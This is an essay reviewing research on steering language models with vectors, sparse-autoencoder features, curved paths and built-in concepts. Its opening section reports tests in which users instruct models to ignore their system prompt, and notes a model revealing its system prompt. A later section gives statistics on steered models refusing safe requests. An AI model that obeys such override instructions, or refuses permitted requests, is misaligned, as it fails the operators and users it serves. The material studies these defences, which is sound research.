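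The case for steering is strongest when a model has to follow a rule that users try to override. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that introduce a concept when added and can suppress it when subtracted. The team, some of whom also worked on AXBENCH, scored suppression on the same scale from 0 to 2, but gave higher scores to answers that left the concept out.

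When users behaved normally, a system prompt kept a concept out of the answers better than a steering vector did, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 on Gemma-3-27B. The next test used 20 rules that a program can check, and users told the model to ignore its system prompt.

| Defence against users who say to ignore the rule | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
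| System prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The vector scored at least twice as high as either prompt. The larger model followed its system prompt less well than the smaller one. This is probably because it is better at following instructions, which makes prompting strong in AXBENCH but here also makes the model more likely to follow an instruction to disobey its system prompt.

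The vector's advantage over a system prompt depended on the attack. When users instead filled the 12B model's prompt with examples of rules being broken, the vector did much better than a system prompt placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it. However, the model was prone to reveal a system prompt placed after the message.

The team trained these vectors on 72 pairs of answers for each concept, after a long search for good settings, so the results don't show that an operator could get the same protection by choosing a feature from a catalogue like Ember's. A score of 0.734 out of 2 also means the steered model often broke the rule or gave a poor answer. A business with an important rule would still need a separate check on the output.

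## Whether steering can be made reliable

An operator can check each request first, rather than only checking the output, and steer only when there is a reason to. Researchers and companies have also tried finding better directions, steering along a curve instead of a straight line, and building a model around concepts that users can adjust.

### Steering only when needed

Much of the harm that steering did to Phi-3 Mini's performance was unnecessary, because O'Brien and colleagues had clamped the refusal feature on every request, even school mathematics problems that contained nothing to refuse. In a further trial, they used a classifier to decide when to steer, an idea they took from earlier work on steering vectors. The classifier was a version of Mistral 7B that the makers of Wild Guard had trained to recognise unsafe prompts. When it classified a prompt as unsafe, the team clamped feature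 22373 to 12, the setting that had cut Phi-3 Mini's GSM8K score by more than half. Phi-3 Mini was meant to answer all other prompts as usual, without the SAE.

| Setting | Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never steer | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Always steer | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Steer if the classifier says "unsafe" | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

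Conditional steering kept nearly three quarters of the gain in refusals and avoided almost all the damage. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, of which 100 are unsafe, constant steering at this strength would make the model refuse about 164 more safe requests for each additional unsafe one, compared with about 11 under conditional steering. The small loss on MMLU may not come from steering, because running Phi-3 Mini on the SAE's copy of its activations lowers the score by about as much even when no feature is changed.

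These results are probably better than an operator would get in practice. The classifier comes from the same project as the test prompts, and O'Brien and colleagues also used it to judge whether the model had refused. The classifier is larger than Phi-3 Mini, so running it on every request removes much of the saving that makes steering attractive. They also warn that attackers can jailbreak classifiers. They tested conditional steering only on single prompts, not on the long Crescendo conversations.

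An operator with a good classifier may not need steering. Refusing every flagged prompt would stop at least as many unsafe requests, since steering only makes a refusal more likely. With steering, however, the model can still answer some of the prompts that the classifier flags by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering when the classifier is unsure about a prompt, which seems a better use of it, though they did not test this.

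Conditional steering also suits refusals better than most other behaviours. A refusal requires no arithmetic, so it hardly matters that the steered model is bad at it. But a business that steers its chatbot to be more formal with certain customers still needs to give them correct answers. Steering only for those customers reduces the number of people who get less accurate answers, but it does not make those answers more accurate.

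The team also tried steering without a classifier by multiplying the refusal feature's existing value, which they hoped would strengthen it only where it was already present. With a factor of 100, the model refused 32.8% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 21.6%, but refused no more of the unsafe ones than before. Larger factors severely lowered its MMLU score, so the team concluded that multiplication could not yet replace a classifier.

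### Finding better directions

Ordinary SAE training doesn't favour directions that later layers will use as their labels suggest. Arad and colleagues dealt with this by discarding features that had little effect on the output. Another option is to learn the directions differently from the start.

Supervised concept vectors are built from labelled examples. A paper in *Science* reported in February 2026 that larger models were easier to steer with these vectors. This is encouraging because much of the evidence against steering comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones most businesses pay for.

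Larger models are easier to steer, but AXBENCH showed that they also respond better to prompts. A customer would still need to know whether steering improves faster than prompting as models grow. Labelled examples don't prevent side effects, which Ong and colleagues found when steering with vectors computed from contrasting prompts.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, still learn features without labels but change what those features are trained to do. Each layer's features have to predict the features of the next layer. The features z_t at layer t first produce a prediction of the next layer's activation. The next layer's encoder turns this prediction into a list of features, ẑ_{t+1}, and training minimises

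‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

where z_{t+1} is the list that the same encoder finds in the real activation. The features at the last layer have to reproduce the model's probabilities for the next token. Training starts there and works backwards, so each layer learns to predict features that training has already tied to the output. The order matters. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Large's features from the first layer to the last, steering shifted the sentiment of its text by 0.174 instead of 0.197.

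They tested the method on eight small models, of which Gemma-2-2B was the largest in the main experiments, and compared it with seven other ways of learning sparse features. The tasks were to write more positive or negative text and to choose true answers on TruthfulQA. To make the comparison fair, they set each method's steering strength so that it changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount. The new features did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. On Gemma-2-2B, they shifted a classifier's probability that the text was positive by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 16 for an ordinary SAE and 19 for the next-best method.

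The TruthfulQA results are harder to interpret because the paper gives Gemma's improvement in accuracy as 0.550, without a clear unit. If this is a fraction, accuracy rose by 55 percentage points, which would be extraordinary for such a small model. If it means 0.55 of a percentage point, the gain is less than one more correct answer on the 163 test questions.

The method is quick enough to try, since training the features for Gemma-2-2B took 12.3 hours on one processor, compared with 8.2 hours for an ordinary SAE and 50 for the rival method that did best on sentiment. However, Kaneko and colleagues added a weighted mixture of features at every layer, with weights computed from labelled examples, rather than choosing a feature by its label. The results suggest that the new features can be combined into better steering vectors, but a customer who picks one from a catalogue might still get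 an effect that doesn't match its label. The comparison also leaves out prompting, and the two tasks provide little evidence about how steering affects the model's other abilities.

### Following the curve

Goodfire attributes unreliable steering to the fact that a direction can be right at first but wrong once the activation has moved further along it. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam gave the example of the days of the week, which models represent as a circle. Steering from Monday to Friday with a difference-in-means vector pushes the activation straight through the inside of the circle, and "the middle of the circle is not a day". The later layers then receive an activation unlike any that occurred in training.

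If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, Friday is three steps from Monday by the shorter route, or about 154 degrees. Pushing the activation in a straight line from Monday to Friday takes it inside the circle, and at the halfway point it is only 22% of the way from the centre to the edge. Following the circle instead takes it along the edge through Sunday and Saturday.

Balsam thinks Ember's steering ignored the curve on which the concept lay, and that this is why its users kept finding that weak steering did nothing, strong steering produced gibberish, and only a narrow range in between worked.

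Goodfire tested the idea with several universities. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, which gave seven points, and fitted a smooth curve through them. They did the same for the model's output probabilities, to get a curve of outputs that the model produces naturally. Then they moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either straight or along the curve, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the natural ones. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was

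d(p, q) = −log Σ √(p_i q_i)

which is zero when they are identical and grows as they overlap less. The table gives the total over the whole path, so lower is better.

| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path was better by a factor of 2.8 on average. Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curved path, but jumped between non-adjacent days on the straight path, where an unrelated token sometimes became more likely than any sensible answer.

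The researchers also worked backwards, starting from a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without using the location of the curve of activations. The path they found for weekdays matched that curve fairly well, with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. (An R² of 1 would be a perfect match.) The match for ages was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line. This is good evidence that the curve plays a part in how the model produces its answers.

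Goodfire calls this geometry "a practical blueprint" for steering, but the curve matters only for settings between the two endpoints. Both paths begin and end at the same points, so someone who wants the model to say "Friday" can put the activation at Friday's point and ignore the path. It is also unclear how much of the sweet spot the geometry explains. Ember's users pushed along single SAE features, not from one known value of a concept to another. If the trouble came from each concept's own curve, one might expect the safe range to differ between concepts, but Anthropic found the same range for all 29 of its features.

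It is also uncertain whether the settings between days mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, October 2026) repeated the weekday experiment on the same model but steered at layer 2 instead of layer 28. As they moved along the circle, the output barely changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. They suggest that the output changes smoothly only when steering happens at a late layer, where the model has little computation left to do.

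They then looked for anything the model might store between two days. Time of day was an obvious candidate, since late on Monday is nearly Tuesday. They gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation for the day up to halfway towards the activation for a neighbouring day. The predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). A push of the same size along the direction that separates "early" from "late" moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

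For a sentence about a flight that leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days but moved towards the centre of the circle, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. For evenly balanced sentences, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than for sentences that were certain. Balsam's claim that the inside of the circle means nothing is therefore a little too strong, at least near the edge. The activations also formed seven clusters in ordinary web text once the researchers had removed the effect of the preceding words.

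Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Weekdays may be an unusually hard case for the continuous view, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts such as colour for future work. Their results are compatible with the curve being a better route from one day to another, but they make it less likely that a slider moved along such a curve would give fine control. The model's behaviour might stay the same over most of the slider's range and change abruptly at a few points.

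The larger problem for a business is that nobody has shown this to work on the behaviours it would want to steer. Wurgaft and colleagues looked only at the next token and chose concepts whose values have a known order. They list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested, and say such concepts may not have a single curve. Emotions might be a more useful case. Balsam says practically every language model arranges them on a wheel by how pleasant and how intense they are, as some psychologists do. He also says following curves has made it much easier to steer models of proteins, for example to control how many blades a propeller-shaped protein has. He gave no figures for either claim in the interview.

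Researchers also have to find the curve. Goodfire is developing tools that look for curves without being told the order of the values, but it calls this "only half the battle", because researchers also need to know what the model computes with the curves. Goodfire still considers SAEs useful for taking activations apart, if people remember their limits.

### Building the model for steering

Guide Labs thinks all of these repairs start too late. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that SAEs and probes "steer fragile artifacts", because the model may never have had adjustable concepts to find. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Steering along two directions at once may not produce the sum of their effects, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's ruined soup recipe suggests. Nguyen also criticises the alternatives, because users can override a system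 prompt, and fine-tuning to suppress one behaviour can damage others unnoticed.

The company's answer is Steerling-8B. Just before the model predicts a token, a part called the concept module rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three things: concepts with names, concepts that the model discovered for itself, and a remainder. The last step, which gives every possible token a score, is linear. Leaving out the discovered concepts, which work in the same way, the score of token v is

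s_v = Σ a_i (w_v · e_i) + w_v · ε

Here a_i is the strength of concept i, e_i is its direction, w_v holds the output weights for the token, and ε is the remainder. Raising a_i by δ therefore changes the token's score by exactly δ(w_v · e_i), regardless of the prompt or the strengths of the other concepts. For example, if w_v · e_i is 0.5 and the user raises the concept by 2, the score rises by 1, which makes the token about 2.7 times as likely relative to any token that the concept does not affect. Raising two concepts together changes the score by the sum of their separate effects.

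No comparable formula exists for steering an ordinary model in its middle layers, because the effect has to pass through many nonlinear layers. But the guarantee for Steerling-8B covers only one prediction. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which starts with blank positions and fills them in over several steps. Guide Labs steers only the positions that are still blank, so the steering fades as they are filled. Once the model has chosen some words, it processes them through ordinary layers, and the formula can't be used to predict what follows. An ordinary model also becomes nearly linear if someone steers it right before the output. Guide Labs' new step was to train the concepts together with the model and make its predictions pass through them.

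Nguyen's demonstration uses an open-ended prompt, "Things to know before you start", followed by the number 1. Without steering, the model writes about installing games on a Mac. Adding a concept for landlord-tenant law is supposed to make the list about that instead. Users can also set a concept's contribution to zero so that the model stops mentioning it.

For a broader test, Guide Labs used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, and had a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model judge the 2,000 texts.

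| | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| With steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |

Steering clearly works in the sense that it makes concepts appear that were almost entirely absent before. The texts kept 84% of their quality score, and Nguyen concludes that steering "does not seriously trade one for the other". That conclusion is somewhat generous, because if the judge gave whole marks from 0 to 2, as in AXBENCH, a mean concept score of 0.783 means that at least a fifth of the texts got no credit for the concept.

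Steerling-8B's score of 0.997 is the harmonic mean of two averages, while AXBENCH computes the harmonic mean for each text and then averages the results. The Eiffel Tower project showed that AXBENCH's method can give less than half the score of the other, so Steerling-8B's score cannot be compared with those from AXBENCH.

The test had no prompting baseline, although one would have been easy to add. Even a base model like Steerling-8B would probably have stayed on tenancy law if given an opening sentence about it. Guide Labs also did not report capability benchmarks for the steered model, and a judge's quality score can miss false statements, as the Goodfire pirate example shows. Most customers would want a model trained to follow instructions, and that training could change how well the concepts work. The published scores cover only adding concepts, not how reliably users can remove or combine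 them.

### What the built-in concepts cost

A model built for steering must also be good enough to use. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares the unsteered Steerling-8B with six open base models of similar size, all trained with at least twice as much computing power.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven benchmarks |
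|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 45.9% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 65.4% | 48.7% | 60.0% |

Steerling-8B's average score is about 11% below the mean of the other six models. It beats two older models but is 19 points behind LLaMA3 8B on MMLU, and LLaDA, another diffusion model, does much better with only about twice the compute. This is respectable for a small company's first large model. But a customer who chose it for its concepts would give up a lot of general ability before any steering, especially since all of these rivals are old.

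The models in the table also differ in their data and training, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the concept module. Guide Labs tested the module's effect separately by training models with and without it over a thousandfold range of compute. The models with the module predicted text slightly worse, and the difference stayed about the same as the models grew. If that holds at larger sizes, it would be practical to build a much larger steerable model. Results from the small models also closely predicted Steerling-8B's loss, which gives the extrapolation some support. However, a developer has to decide to include the module before training starts, whereas anyone can train an SAE for an existing open model.

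### Whether the concepts mean what their labels say

Training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable without making it so. The training rewards the model both for activating "tenancy law" on texts with that label and for predicting the next words well. The model might do both by letting the concept carry other useful information, such as a formal tone or a tendency to recommend lawyers. The concept would still match its label when checked, but turning it up would also change the tone and the advice. The model could also keep information about tenancy law in unnamed concepts or in the remainder, in which case setting the named concept to zero would not remove the subject.

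The labels can also be wrong. Guide Labs used an automated pipeline, Atlas, to label over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Nobody could check that many labels by hand, and training on a mistaken label builds the mistake into the model.

Guide Labs has a partial reply. It found that as its models grew, they detected concepts more accurately, the concepts became less entangled with one another, more of each prediction passed through concepts, and the concepts' directions matched their labels better. The drop in entanglement is consistent with each concept carrying less unrelated information. The match with labels is weaker evidence, because it is close to what the training rewards. Fel and colleagues found with Mechanistic Shaping that an internal measure can become less trustworthy once a model is trained against it.

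Guide Labs also argues that explanations added after training have no guarantee of being faithful, while Steerling-8B uses its concepts to compute each output. The sum that produces a token's score does show exactly how much a concept contributed, but it can't show that the concept's name completely describes that contribution. The rise in the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 is better evidence that many of the names are at least partly right. To find out what else the concepts do, Guide Labs could steer with each of them and score the resulting texts for dozens of unrelated behaviours, as Ong and colleagues did with steering vectors. The company calls Steerling-8B a first step and "not a fully transparent model".
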